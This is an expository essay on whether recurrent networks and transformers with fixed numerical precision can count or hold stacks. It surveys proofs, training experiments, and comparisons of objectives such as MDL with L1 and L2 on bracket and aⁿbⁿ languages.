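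A long input does not by itself make a trained network fail. The Gated DeltaNets in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* stayed accurate while tracking 64,000 variable assignments, which needs only a fixed number of states. Recurrent networks generalised less well on the hardest tasks, which include swapping variables.

A likely reason for the contrast is that a network with a few well-separated states can correct small errors. If the state drifts slightly, the next update can pull it back. An LSTM cell that counts can't correct errors this way, because 100.3 is as stable a value as 100, so small errors add up until the count is wrong.

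### What exact counting requires of the weights

For the simplest counting network, we know exactly which weights work. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, studied a single ReLU cell:

hₜ = max(0, r · hₜ₋₁ + s)

Here r is the recurrent weight, and the step s equals u for an opening bracket and d for a closing one. The cell starts at 0 and accepts a string if it ends at 0. Since it can't go below 0, it ignores surplus closing brackets, so the most it can check is that every opening bracket is closed later. El-Naggar and colleagues proved that it checks this correctly for every string if and only if u > 0, d = −u and r = 1.

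The argument that these conditions are necessary goes roughly as follows:

1. The cell must reject a single opening bracket, so u is positive. It must accept a single closing bracket, so d is not positive.
2. A zero or negative r already fails on the string (().
3. If r is greater than 1, old values grow. After n opening and n closing brackets, the cell is still positive for large n, so it rejects a balanced string.
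4. If r is between 0 and 1, old values fade. After n opening brackets and n − 1 closing ones, the cell has dropped to zero for large n, so it accepts a string with an unclosed bracket.
5. With r = 1, the cell must be at zero after n brackets of each kind, so u + d cannot be positive. It must still be above zero after n opening and n − 1 closing brackets, for every n, so u + d cannot be negative either. Hence d = −u.

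Any deviation therefore produces an error at some finite length. If u is 1 and d is −1.001, for example, the cell accepts 1,001 opening brackets followed by 1,000 closing ones.

The ReLU networks that El-Naggar and colleagues trained never met the conditions exactly. In the most common training setups, weights that meet them were not at a minimum of the loss, so gradient descent could lower the loss by moving away from an exact counter. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) reports a similar result for linear recurrent networks, which have no squashing function or ReLU. The trained networks came close to the conditions for exact counting, and closer when trained on longer strings, but did not fully meet them.

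An LSTM should have an easier task in one respect. Its gates don't need one exact weight, because a gate rounds to exactly 1 for any large enough input. But training rarely produces gates this saturated. El-Naggar and colleagues quickly inspected their 2022 LSTMs and found saturation in only a few. One reason may be that the sigmoid flattens out. Its slope is about 0.007 at an input of 5 and 0.00005 at 10, so gradient descent moves a gate more slowly as it gets closer to 1.

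This may also explain why a ReLU network did best in the 2022 experiments. A ReLU cell has no gates to saturate, so training can occasionally get very close to the right weights, even though most runs end far from them.

### Does training reward the wrong network?

Lan and colleagues argue that the problem is the objective, the quantity that training minimises. If an inexact network scores better on it than an exact one, better training will not help.

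The training data make this plausible. The random process that generates them produces a string with n of 73 or more with probability 0.7⁷³, or about once in 200 billion strings. An LSTM that fails only from n = 73 onwards therefore incurs almost no extra loss on average, even with unlimited training data from the same source. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding would remove such a small contribution from the average loss.

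The experiment compared the golden network with the best trained one under four objectives. The baseline is cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives high probability to the symbols that come next. Two others add a standard penalty on large weights, either the sum of their absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2). The fourth is minimum description length (MDL).

MDL formalises the idea that a good explanation is a short one. Suppose we want to send someone the training data by first sending the network and then using its predictions to compress the strings. The MDL score is the total number of bits:

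MDL = |H| + |D:H|

|H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number needed for the data once the receiver has the network. A network that ignores the pattern makes the second term large, while one that memorises the strings makes the first term large.

The result depends on how we write down the weights. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction. Each whole number in the fraction takes one bit more than twice its number of binary digits, and the sign takes one more bit. The golden network's weight of 127, or 127/1, takes 19 bits, and a weight of 0.737, or 737/1000, takes 43. The L2 penalties are in the opposite order, at 16,129 for 127 and 0.54 for 0.737.

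Lan and colleagues also varied the weights around each network to look for better scores nearby. The table gives the lowest scores they found, with the penalties multiplied by 0.1:

| Objective | Near the golden network | Near the best trained network | Near the best network trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
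| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

Of the four, only MDL clearly favours the golden network. It was also the only penalised objective under which the golden network scored better than all nearby networks. With L1 or L2, some nearby networks scored better but made more mistakes.

Penalties on large weights do seem to work against saturated gates, even though the golden network's weights are larger than they need to be. If we reduced its gate inputs from 127 to 18, the input and forget gates would still round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The L2 score would fall by a factor of about 50, to around 800, which is still far above 42.3.

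The search around the golden network is weaker evidence. It covered only a two-dimensional slice of the 108-dimensional weight space. Almost any step away from round numbers such as 127 produces fractions that take more bits to write, so a hand-built network with round weights would probably look like a minimum of the MDL score even if it counted wrongly. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their search is not exhaustive, that an exact network might be a minimum under L1 or L2 elsewhere, and that some inexact network might have a better MDL score than the golden one.

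### Evolving a counter

Gradient descent can't minimise the MDL score, because the number of bits jumps when a weight changes slightly. In their earlier paper on MDL, Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with 125,000 random networks. At each step it picks two at random, copies the one with the better MDL score, randomly changes the copy, and replaces the other network with it. A change can alter a weight or add or remove a unit or connection.

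For aⁿbⁿ, one training set had 100 strings, with n up to 14, and the other had 500, with n up to 22. The winning networks made no mistakes on the next 1,001 values of n. The network trained on the larger set has a single hidden unit that counts. This unit adds 2 for each a and subtracts 1 at every step, so its value rises by 1 on an a and falls by 1 on a b.

Because the network is so small, Lan and colleagues could follow the value of every unit through an arbitrary string. After k of the a's the counter holds k, and after k of the b's it holds n − k. From this they proved that, with exact arithmetic, every predicted probability is correct to within one in a million for every n. They gave similar proofs for several other languages, including aⁿbⁿcⁿ. For comparison, they trained Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs in 84 configurations, and none was perfect on these tasks.

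The evolved networks differ from the LSTMs in more than their objective. Their building blocks include units with no squashing function, and their weights are written in a way that gives a short encoding to a recurrent weight of exactly 1, the value El-Naggar and colleagues proved necessary for a ReLU cell to count. Their success may therefore owe as much to the available building blocks and the weight encoding as to the general principle of short descriptions.

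MDL does not guarantee a perfect result either. With the smaller training set for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the winning network reached only 96.5 per cent accuracy. The genetic algorithm was at fault here rather than the objective, because it failed to find the perfect network from the larger set, which would also have had a better MDL score on the smaller one.

Abudy and colleagues (2025) started from golden networks and tested whether further training preserved them. They used six languages and measured how far the cross-entropy on test strings was above the best possible value. When the genetic algorithm could change the whole network, the cross-entropy for aⁿbⁿ was 0.1 per cent above the optimum with MDL, 0.2 with L1, 11.4 with L2 and 13.0 with no penalty. For balanced brackets, the figures in the same order were 0.1, 7.5, 10.7 and 15.1 per cent.

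A second experiment compared the objectives more fairly, because the algorithm could change only the weights. The differences between objectives were much smaller than in the first experiment. For aⁿbⁿ, all four ended within 0.2 per cent of the optimum. For brackets, MDL ended 0.1 per cent from the optimum and the others 1.1 to 1.3 per cent. But the test gives each string its natural probability, so mistakes at large n hardly affect the score, and a network could stay within 0.2 per cent of the optimum and still fail at n = 50.

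Abudy and colleagues also used gradient descent on three of the languages, and performance on the test strings became slightly worse with L1, L2 and no penalty. They could not include MDL here, so the claim in their abstract that MDL selects perfect solutions "independently of the optimization algorithm" goes beyond what they tested. MDL failed to preserve one perfect network, for a small fragment of English, and the network that replaced it gave zero probability to some correct symbols. They add that their tasks are small and that genetic algorithms are still slower than gradient descent.

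### Can the network read its own count?

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, give limited precision a larger role. They point out that an LSTM's output layer receives the cell value c only through tanh, so the layer cannot tell large counts apart.

This is true, but it doesn't explain the failures in the table, because aⁿbⁿ only requires a test for zero. Dave and colleagues also observed that the count in the cell itself collapsed when closing brackets arrived. They attributed this to the gates and to a training objective that acts on h and not directly on c.

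Their experiments also raise doubt about whether such networks count at all. They trained LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols, with three kinds of incorrect strings. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, average accuracy was 99 per cent when the incorrect strings were random, 90 per cent when they were a limited number of edits away from a correct string, and 74 per cent when they were near misses such as aⁿ⁻¹bⁿ⁺¹cⁿ.

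Dave and colleagues then froze the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the output layer. On the near misses, these networks also averaged 74 per cent. The best fully trained LSTM reached 87 per cent, so some runs learned something useful, but training the recurrent weights did not improve the average. Both kinds of network did far better than chance without a trained counter.

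### Separating the explanations

Comparing scores is the simplest way to distinguish a bad objective from a bad search. If an exact network scores better than the one that training found, the search failed, as with the evolved networks for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. If the exact network scores worse, the objective is the problem, as with L1 and L2 in the LSTM experiment. Plain cross-entropy is an intermediate case because the two scores are almost equal. It barely pushes gradient descent toward an exact counter and, with a finite training set, pushes it slightly toward an inexact one.

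Unsaturated gates are compatible with these explanations, because they describe what is wrong with the finished network, while the objective and the search might explain how it got that way. One could test the gates' role by taking a trained LSTM, setting the forget and input gates of its counting cell to exactly 1 on every symbol it counts, and measuring the breaking length again. A large increase would show that the gates were the main problem. If the network still failed at a similar length, unequal steps or the output layer would be more likely causes. The results so far suggest that the main cause will vary between networks. The LSTMs of Lan, El-Naggar and Suzgun and their colleagues returned to zero too early, as expected if the count leaks, while the LSTM of Weiss and colleagues returned too late.

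Suzgun and colleagues found that LSTMs benefit from longer training strings, which fits the view that ordinary training gives too little weight to large counts. One could test that view by starting an LSTM at the golden weights, training it further on cross-entropy alone, and recording its breaking length during training. If the breaking length falls when most training strings are short but not when all lengths are equally common, the choice of training strings matters more than the lack of an MDL penalty.

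## Can a network of fixed precision hold a stack?

A stack takes far more memory than a counter, because it must record the kinds and order of the open brackets as well as their number. After m opening brackets of k kinds, there are kᵐ possible stacks. A memory of p bits has only 2ᵖ values, so each stack can have its own value only if m is at most p/log₂k. With 24 bits, a counter can reach about 16.8 million, but a stack can hold at most 24 symbols of two kinds, or 12 symbols of four kinds. Each extra bit doubles the counter's range but adds room for only one more symbol when there are two kinds.

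The number of bits a stack needs grows linearly with the input length n. Logarithmic precision is enough for a counter, but it limits a stack to a depth of about log n.

### A stack in a single number

With exact fractions, one unit can hold a stack of any depth. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, store a stack of 0s and 1s as a number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the top symbol first after the point. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1, and q = 0 means that the stack is empty. Let clip(x) be the function that turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. The operations on a symbol s are then:

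- **Push s:** q becomes q/4 + s/2 + 1/4.
- **Pop s:** q becomes 4q − 2s − 1.
- **Read the top:** clip(4q − 2) gives the top symbol.
- **Test for empty:** clip(4q) gives 0 if the stack is empty and 1 otherwise.

Dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right, which makes room for the new symbol. Here is what happens if we push 1, 0 and 1 and then remove them again:

| Operation | Calculation | New q | In base 4 | Top symbol |
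|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push 1 | 0/4 + 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Push 0 | (3/4)/4 + 1/4 | 7/16 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Push 1 | (7/16)/4 + 3/4 | 55/64 | 0.313 | 1 |
| Pop 1 | 4 · 55/64 − 3 | 7/16 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Pop 0 | 4 · 7/16 − 1 | 3/4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Pop 1 | 4 · 3/4 − 3 | 0 | 0 | none |

Using base 4 for two symbols leaves some digits unused, which creates a gap between the values of q for different top symbols. If the top symbol is 0, q is at least 1/4 and below 1/2, and if it is 1, q is at least 3/4. A single clipped sum can therefore distinguish the two cases at any stack depth. In ordinary binary, 0.0111…1 and 0.1 have different first digits but can be arbitrarily close, so no fixed weights would separate them.

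The network also has to choose between pushing and popping, and its units can only add their inputs and clip the sum. Siegelmann and Sontag solve this with a control value c that is either 0 or 1. Since q lies between 0 and 1, clip(q + c − 1) equals q if c is 1, and 0 if c is 0. The network can calculate the result of every possible operation, set all but one of the results to 0, and add them up.

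Two such stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. One stack holds the part of the tape to the left of the machine's current position and the other holds the rest, so the machine moves along the tape by popping a symbol from one stack and pushing it onto the other. Siegelmann and Sontag prove that for every function a Turing machine can compute, some finite network with rational weights computes it. The network takes four updates per step of the machine, plus time proportional to the input's length. By their estimate, which they call very conservative, 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, one that can run any program.

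The theorem needs unlimited precision because the tape can keep growing, and unlimited time because the machine may keep running long after the input ends. Extra time alone would not help a network with a fixed number of bits. Once the input has ended, the network must eventually return to an earlier memory value, and from then on it repeats itself. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that no algorithm can decide, for every exact network of this kind, whether a given unit ever reaches 0. For a fixed-precision network without further input, one could in principle find out by running it until a memory value recurs and checking whether the unit has reached 0.

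### Twelve symbols in 32 bits

Weiss and colleagues object that this encoding quickly runs out of precision on a real computer. They estimate that a 32-bit floating-point number can hold about 15 pushes of the symbol 0. The correct figure is 12, because each symbol takes one base-4 digit, or two bits, and the format can hold 24 significant bits without rounding.

Pushing a thirteenth 0 leaves q unchanged. After twelve 0s, q is 0.0101…01 in binary, with 24 places after the point. The next push should add two more places, but that would take 25 significant digits. As with the stalled counter, the exact result lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds back to the old value. If the symbol 0 stands for a round bracket, the network accepts 13 opening brackets followed by 12 closing ones.

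Thirteen 1s cause the opposite error. The exact value is so close to 1 that it rounds to 1. Popping a 1 then gives 4 − 3 = 1, so the stack never becomes empty, no matter how many closing brackets arrive.

This stack makes a mistake on a string of 25 symbols, while the stalled counter in the golden network made its first mistake on a string of more than 33 million. Moving to 64-bit numbers, with 53 significant digits, raises the stack's depth only from 12 to 26.

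A denser code allows a slightly deeper stack. Lan and colleagues hand-designed a network that stores its stack as an integer in base 3, with the digit 2 for a round bracket and 1 for a square one. To push a bracket, the network multiplies the integer by 3 and adds the new digit. To pop one, it divides by 3 and drops the remainder, which is the top symbol. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every such integer of up to 15 digits, since 3¹⁵ is about 14.3 million.

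### Spreading the stack over many units

A network can give each position in the stack its own units instead of packing the whole stack into one number. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt et al., 2020) studies this design with a fixed number of bits per unit. Dyck-k is the language of balanced brackets of k kinds. The paper defines Dyck-(k, m) as the strings of Dyck-k in which at most m brackets are open at any time.

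For any fixed k and m, Dyck-(k, m) is regular. An automaton can use one state for each possible list of open brackets, which makes 1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ states, plus a dead state. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) places bounded-depth brackets in a smaller class, the star-free languages, which excludes parity. By this classification, Dyck-(k, m) is simpler than parity, although it can require far more states.

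Hewitt and colleagues prove that a recurrent network needs only on the order of m log k units. Their LSTM divides its cells into m slots, with the bottom of the stack in slot 1, and works as follows:

1. At an opening bracket, the candidate g offers the bracket's code to every slot, but the input gate is open only at the first empty one. The forget gate is 1 everywhere, so the other slots keep their contents.
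2. At a closing bracket, the forget gate is 0 at the top filled slot and at the empty slots after it, which erases the top bracket. It stays at 1 for the slots below.
3. After each symbol, the output gate passes only the top filled slot into h. The gates can then see where the top is, and the last layer can see which closing bracket fits.

On the string `([]`, for example, the round bracket goes into slot 1 and the square one into slot 2. The closing bracket then clears slot 2, and the round bracket becomes visible again. When the network predicts which symbols can come next, it allows an opening bracket only if slot m is empty, and the end of the string only if every slot is empty.

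Writing one of k kinds in binary takes ⌈log₂k⌉ digits, where the brackets mean rounding up. But the readout is a weighted sum, and a sum weighted to detect the digits 01 would be just as large for 11. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also store the opposite of each digit, so that only the right code gives the largest sum. A further ⌈log₂k⌉ − 1 units keep the readout's numbers simple. Each slot thus has 3⌈log₂k⌉ − 1 units, and the network has m times as many.

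For example, Hewitt and colleagues take 100,000 kinds of brackets, to match a large vocabulary, and a depth of 3. Each code has 17 digits and each slot has 50 units, so the network's three slots have 150 units in total. They compare this with 10²⁰ units for a network with one unit per automaton state. That number is too high, since the automaton has only about 10¹⁵ states, but a network with 10¹⁵ units couldn't be built either.

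They also prove that no recurrent design can do better than order m log k. The memory must distinguish kᵐ stacks, so d units of p bits each must satisfy dp ≥ m log₂k. In the example, this is about 50 bits, which would fit into two 32-bit numbers. The construction needs 150 units because it stores little more than one bit in each. Its size grows at the optimal rate with m and k, but it is far from the smallest possible memory.

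The Elman network has no gates, so Hewitt and colleagues give it two copies of the stack. One copy shifts as if the next symbol were an opening bracket and the other as if it were a closing bracket, and a large negative input then erases the wrong copy. With only one kind of bracket, this design is a counter from 0 to m with 2m units. The number of filled slots represents the count, so the design does not conflict with the proof by Weiss and colleagues that an Elman network cannot count up and down in binary.

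A finite-state network can push, pop and read any combination of symbols on a stack, up to a depth set by the network's size. A small depth may be enough for human language. Hewitt and colleagues cite studies in which clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three levels deep.

### Do networks learn stacks?

Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of exactly the size their formula gives, for 2 to 128 kinds of brackets and nesting depths of 3 and 5. The training strings had at most 84 symbols for depth 3 and 180 for depth 5, and the test strings were up to twice as long. After 20 million training symbols, the average error in predicting the right closing bracket was below 0.0001 in every setting.

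With 128 kinds and depth 5, there are about 34 billion different full stacks, and the training data could have included at most 0.06 per cent of them, so the network cannot have learned each stack as a separate case. But the test strings were longer than the training strings and no deeper, so we can't conclude anything about depth 6 from the result.

A network that works is harder to find when the language has no depth limit. Lan and colleagues used their genetic algorithm on Dyck-2, with 20,000 training strings. They first built the base-3 network by hand to confirm that a solution existed, then gave the search the building blocks this network needs, such as units that multiply their inputs. The search did not find this network or an equally good one. The best network it found gave suitable probabilities to all possible next symbols at 99.3 per cent of steps, compared with 89.0 per cent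 for the best conventionally trained network.

The MDL score was 147,804 bits for the hand-built network and 148,497 for the evolved one. Lower is better, so the objective favoured the stack, but the search failed to find it. Lan and colleagues suggest that a stack may be hard to evolve because it works only when complete. A network that can push but not pop gains nothing from pushing, so selection does not favour it.

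Abudy and colleagues avoided this difficulty by starting their search from the hand-built network. When the algorithm could change the whole network, the cross-entropy on test strings ended 2.0 per cent above the optimum with MDL, 16.1 with L1, 21.3 with L2 and 12.5 with no penalty. Even with MDL, the search replaced the original network with one that takes 327 bits to describe instead of 579 but fits the data slightly worse. The total MDL score fell from about 2,700 to 2,457 bits, so this time the inexact network was better by the objective itself.

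The amount of data may explain the difference. Abudy and colleagues trained on batches of 500 strings. With so few strings, including the full stack may lengthen the network's description by more than it shortens the description of the data. The smaller network could still contain a working stack and give slightly wrong probabilities. Their test would not settle this, because its strings have at most ten symbols, so no more than five brackets are open at once.

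Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the depth of the stack is a separate problem from the length of the input. Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, trained small Mamba-2 networks on sequences of instructions that write a bit, undo the last write, do nothing or read the current bit, so each write is a push and each undo is a pop. A two-layer network was right on 98.6 per cent of sequences of up to 50 instructions and 87.4 per cent of those with 51 to 100. On sequences of up to 50 instructions with 11 writes followed by 10 undos, its accuracy fell to 41 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

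Zhou concludes that the network learned to flip the current bit at each undo instead of retrieving the earlier one. This shortcut works whenever the last two bits differ, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Ten flips cancel out, so after ten undos a network that only flipped would answer with the last bit written, which would be right half the time if the bits were random.

The test was also less familiar to the network than its length suggests. A training sequence of 50 instructions contained only three or four writes on average, so stacks of 11 bits were extremely rare. Zhou also notes that the proof that two-layer state-space models can handle bounded nesting may not extend to Mamba-2, so the failure might reflect limits in what the design can represent as well as in what training finds.

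*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) reports that a small transformer was right on all flat expressions of length 1,000 but on none of the form ((id)), which has five symbols. After training on deeper expressions, it could handle up to seven levels of nesting, but it then failed on long inputs. A second design, in which cells update by local interaction, showed the same trade-off.

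A network can also seem to have a stack when it has only a counter. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) describes small classifiers that recover the stack depth from a transformer's internal activations. Depth is a single number, and the languages studied require only counters, so this is evidence that the transformer keeps a count, not that it stores symbols.

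### Stacks supplied from outside

Networks do much better if their designers supply the stack. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. One of the designs was a simple recurrent network attached to a stack, whose entries are lists of eight numbers. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that the best of ten runs got right on three tasks that need a stack:

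| Task | Guessing | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer | Network with stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out stack instructions | 50 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 57.5 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a string | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic with brackets | 20 | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 96.1 |

Delétang and colleagues examined some of these networks and found that they used the stack as expected. To reverse a string, the network pushed every symbol until the input ended and then popped them all. The stack did not help on a fourth task, solving equations with an unknown, where the network with a stack scored 56.2 per cent and the LSTM scored 67.8. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to the need to try several values for the unknown.

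These networks learned when to push and pop, which is easier than learning to build a stack. The stack was also finite, so the whole system still has finitely many states. Delétang and colleagues made the stack large enough that it never filled up in their tests.

The external stack is not always exact either. To make it trainable by gradient descent, its designers let the network mix operations, for instance 99 per cent push and 1 per cent no change. If every push has a weight of 0.99, after 100 further pushes only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of an entry is still in the right place. Delétang and colleagues suggest that such small errors may explain why accuracy sometimes falls slightly on longer inputs.

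More recent designs add stacks to larger networks. *StackTrans* (2025) places them between the layers of a transformer and reports that a language model with 360 million parameters outperformed several open models two to three times its size. This suggests that a stack is useful for ordinary text, but it does not show how many levels of nesting the network can handle.

### Does a depth limit weaken the claim?

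"Implements a stack of depth m" is a weaker claim than "implements a stack". Dyck-(2, 5) and Dyck-2 are different languages, and a fixed-precision network can recognise only the first. Testing on longer strings cannot distinguish the two claims if the depth stays the same. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026), for example, uses 30 kinds of brackets nested at most five deep to test whether a model learns the underlying stack rule. The model is trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on random strings of up to 2,560. A network that can store only five open brackets could pass that test.

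The two are much closer as claims about mechanism. If we can say that a laptop counts despite its limited memory, we can also say that a network uses a stack, and "of depth m" only states a limit that every physical stack has. The limit matters more here than for a counter, because a stack that stops at 5 or 12 can fail on a short string, while a counter that stops at 16.8 million will rarely mislead anyone.

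The two designs also differ in what limits their depth. The fraction-coded stack becomes deeper if we give its number more bits and leave the weights alone, much like Miller and Chomsky's device F. The slot design needs new units with new weights. Hewitt and colleagues' construction specifies these weights for every m, because each slot follows the same pattern. A trained network has no such rule, and its training doesn't determine what a sixth slot would do.

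The two designs also behave differently when the stack is full. The fraction overflows, losing or corrupting symbols without warning. When m brackets are already open, the slot network gives a low probability to any further opening bracket, as Dyck-(k, m) requires.

If the evidence shows that a network pushes and pops in the same way whatever the stack contains, at every depth up to m, then saying it holds a stack up to depth m is the claim that it holds a stack, with the limit stated. If we know only that its answers are right up to depth m, the claim is weaker, because a network could also give those answers by using a long list of states.

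## Does the argument apply to transformers, whose memory grows with the input?

The proof that a fixed-precision network is a finite automaton applies only to networks whose memory has a fixed size. A transformer's memory grows with the input, because it stores new vectors for every symbol it reads. Fixed precision still limits transformers, but the limit comes from how they read this memory, not from its size.

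A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer every position of the input has its own vector. Attention is the step that carries information from one position to another. The layer first computes a query, a key and a value at each position, all of them vectors. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at each earlier position j, which gives a score sᵢⱼ. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

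αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The result at position i is the average of the earlier values, weighted by αᵢⱼ. A layer can have several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately.

If a transformer has L layers, and each key and value has d numbers of p bits, the stored keys and values take 2Lndp bits after n symbols. The pigeonhole argument fails at its first step because different prefixes aⁱ and aʲ produce records of different lengths, so they cannot produce the same memory. In this respect a transformer resembles the automaton with two reading heads, which recognises aⁿbⁿ because it can look at the input in two places.

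The transformer's output, however, depends on the vector at the last position. That vector has a fixed number of bits and receives information about earlier symbols only through weighted averages.

### Counting by averaging

Suppose an attention head gives every earlier symbol the same weight, and the value is 1 for an a and 0 for a b. Its output is the fraction of a's, which is exactly ½ for every string in aⁿbⁿ. Another head can check that no a follows a b. In a string of N symbols, replacing one b with an a changes the first head's output by 1/N. If the string has just one more a than b's, the output is only 1/(2N) above ½.

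Now suppose the computer stores this average in bfloat16. The next number above ½ is 1/256 away and the next one below is 1/512 away, so small deviations disappear:

- With 129 a's and 128 b's, the average is 129/257, or about 0.50195. It rounds to ½, and the network accepts the string.
- A surplus b first goes unnoticed with 256 a's and 257 b's, because the spacing is finer below ½.

The shortest input that causes an error therefore has 257 symbols. This assumes that the sum itself is accurate, which is reasonable because real systems often add up the terms in 32 bits and round only the result. If they also keep the result in 32 bits, the shortest such input has 16,777,217 symbols.

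With a better choice of values, the problem appears only in much longer strings. If an a counts as +1 and a b as −1, the average is 0 for a balanced string and 1/N for a string with one surplus a. Floating-point numbers lie very close together near zero, so bfloat16 can distinguish 1/N from 0 until N is around 10³⁸. The weights are all equal, so the terms still cancel after the weights are rounded. A 32-bit sum of such terms is exact for n up to at least 65,000.

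The later layers must then respond to a signal that shrinks as the string grows. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difficulty remains even with unlimited precision. In a fixed transformer with L layers reading a string of length N, changing one symbol other than the last changes the output by at most a constant times (ln N)ᴸ⁻¹/N. This is because the attention scores in a fixed network are bounded, so no symbol can get an attention weight much larger than 1/N, and each further layer adds at most a logarithmic factor. A network that must decide by a fixed margin will therefore fail on aⁿbⁿ once the strings are long enough, because changing a single symbol can always change the answer.

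Normalising vectors between layers can enlarge a small difference, but the architecture in this proof does not include this step. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn that normalisation can change the results drastically, depending on how it is modelled.

### What a fixed number of bits allows

In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) showed that a class of fixed-precision transformers recognises exactly the languages definable in a small temporal logic. These transformers have no information about positions, and each position attends only to strictly earlier ones. A formula in the logic can state which symbol is at the current position, combine statements with "and" and "not", and state that something held at some earlier position. We evaluate the formula just after the end of the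 string. For example, "at some earlier position there is an a with nothing before it" defines the strings that begin with a.

These languages are a proper subset of the regular languages, namely those whose smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. An automaton that counts to five and stops fits this description. The two-state automaton for parity does not, because it switches back and forth between its states. Neither does the automaton for strings that end in b, which switches states whenever the last symbol changes. So a transformer of this kind cannot recognize some languages that a two-state automaton can, even though its memory grows without limit.

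The proof that the logic covers every such transformer runs roughly as follows:

1. Each stored number has finitely many possible values, so we can write every operation on a fixed set of numbers as a finite list of cases. Only the sums over earlier positions need more work.
2. The attention weights add up to 1, and the number format has a smallest positive value. Only a limited number of weights can therefore be above zero. For 32-bit numbers the limit is about 7 × 10⁴⁴.
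3. Each weighted sum thus has a bounded number of terms, and the logic can count up to any fixed bound. "At least two a's", for instance, means an earlier a that itself has an a before it.

For the converse, a head must detect whether some statement ψ was true at an earlier position. If it attends equally to all the earlier positions where ψ was true, and there are too many, every weight rounds to zero and the head gives the same output as if there were none. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second head. Suppose the weights round to zero whenever two or more positions share the attention, and ψ is true at positions 1, 3 and 5. The first head is right at positions 2 and 3 but fails at 4 and 5, which each have two earlier positions where ψ is true. The network then marks each position where ψ is true and the first head detected an earlier case, which here is only position 3. The second head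 attends only to marked positions, so it gives the right answer at positions 4 and 5. Together, the two heads are enough to get the right answer at every position.

Step 2 depends on the arithmetic. If a computer added up the softmax denominator one term at a time in bfloat16, the total would stall at 256, just as the golden counter does. Equal weights would then stay at 1/256, no matter how many there were, so there could be any number of them. The language might not be one of those in the theorem, but it should still be regular. Li and Cotterell cite a 2024 result that first-order logic can describe sums with rounding after every term, and this logic defines only star-free languages, which are regular.

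They also trained transformers with five layers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The table gives the best accuracy in 15 runs, where guessing would give about 50 per cent:

| Strings to accept | Within the theorem's class | Transformer (%) | LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | No | 83.3 | 100 |
| Even number of b's | No | 52.1 | 100 |
| One kind of bracket, at most two deep | No | 83.4 | 100 |
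| ab repeated any number of times | No | 87.7 | 100 |
| Contains ab | No | 62.1 | 100 |
| Ends in b | No | 64.8 | 100 |
| Begins with b | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Contains an a | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Contains an a and, anywhere later, a b | Yes | 100 | 100 |

The results match the theorem closely, but the theorem does not explain them. The networks used 32-bit numbers, and 500 symbols is far too short for the weights to vanish, as Li and Cotterell point out. For aⁿbⁿ, the head with values +1 and −1 would separate all the test strings, but training did not find it or anything equally good. For the other failures, the small size of the networks may also have contributed.

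### Adding information about positions

Practical transformers usually have some access to positions, and two papers from 2026 extend the theorem in this direction.

In local attention, a head sees only the last few positions. Li and Cotterell (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* that combining local with ordinary attention adds an operator for "at the previous position". The network can then recognise strings that end in b, strings that contain ab, and repetitions of ab. It still cannot recognise brackets nested two levels deep. Local attention alone is much weaker, because whether the network accepts a string then depends only on the last few symbols, as in Maass and Sontag's networks with unbounded noise.

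The best window is a single symbol. A head that attends to one position can pass that position's symbol from layer to layer, whereas a head with equal weights over the last three positions can detect whether an a is among them but not where it is.

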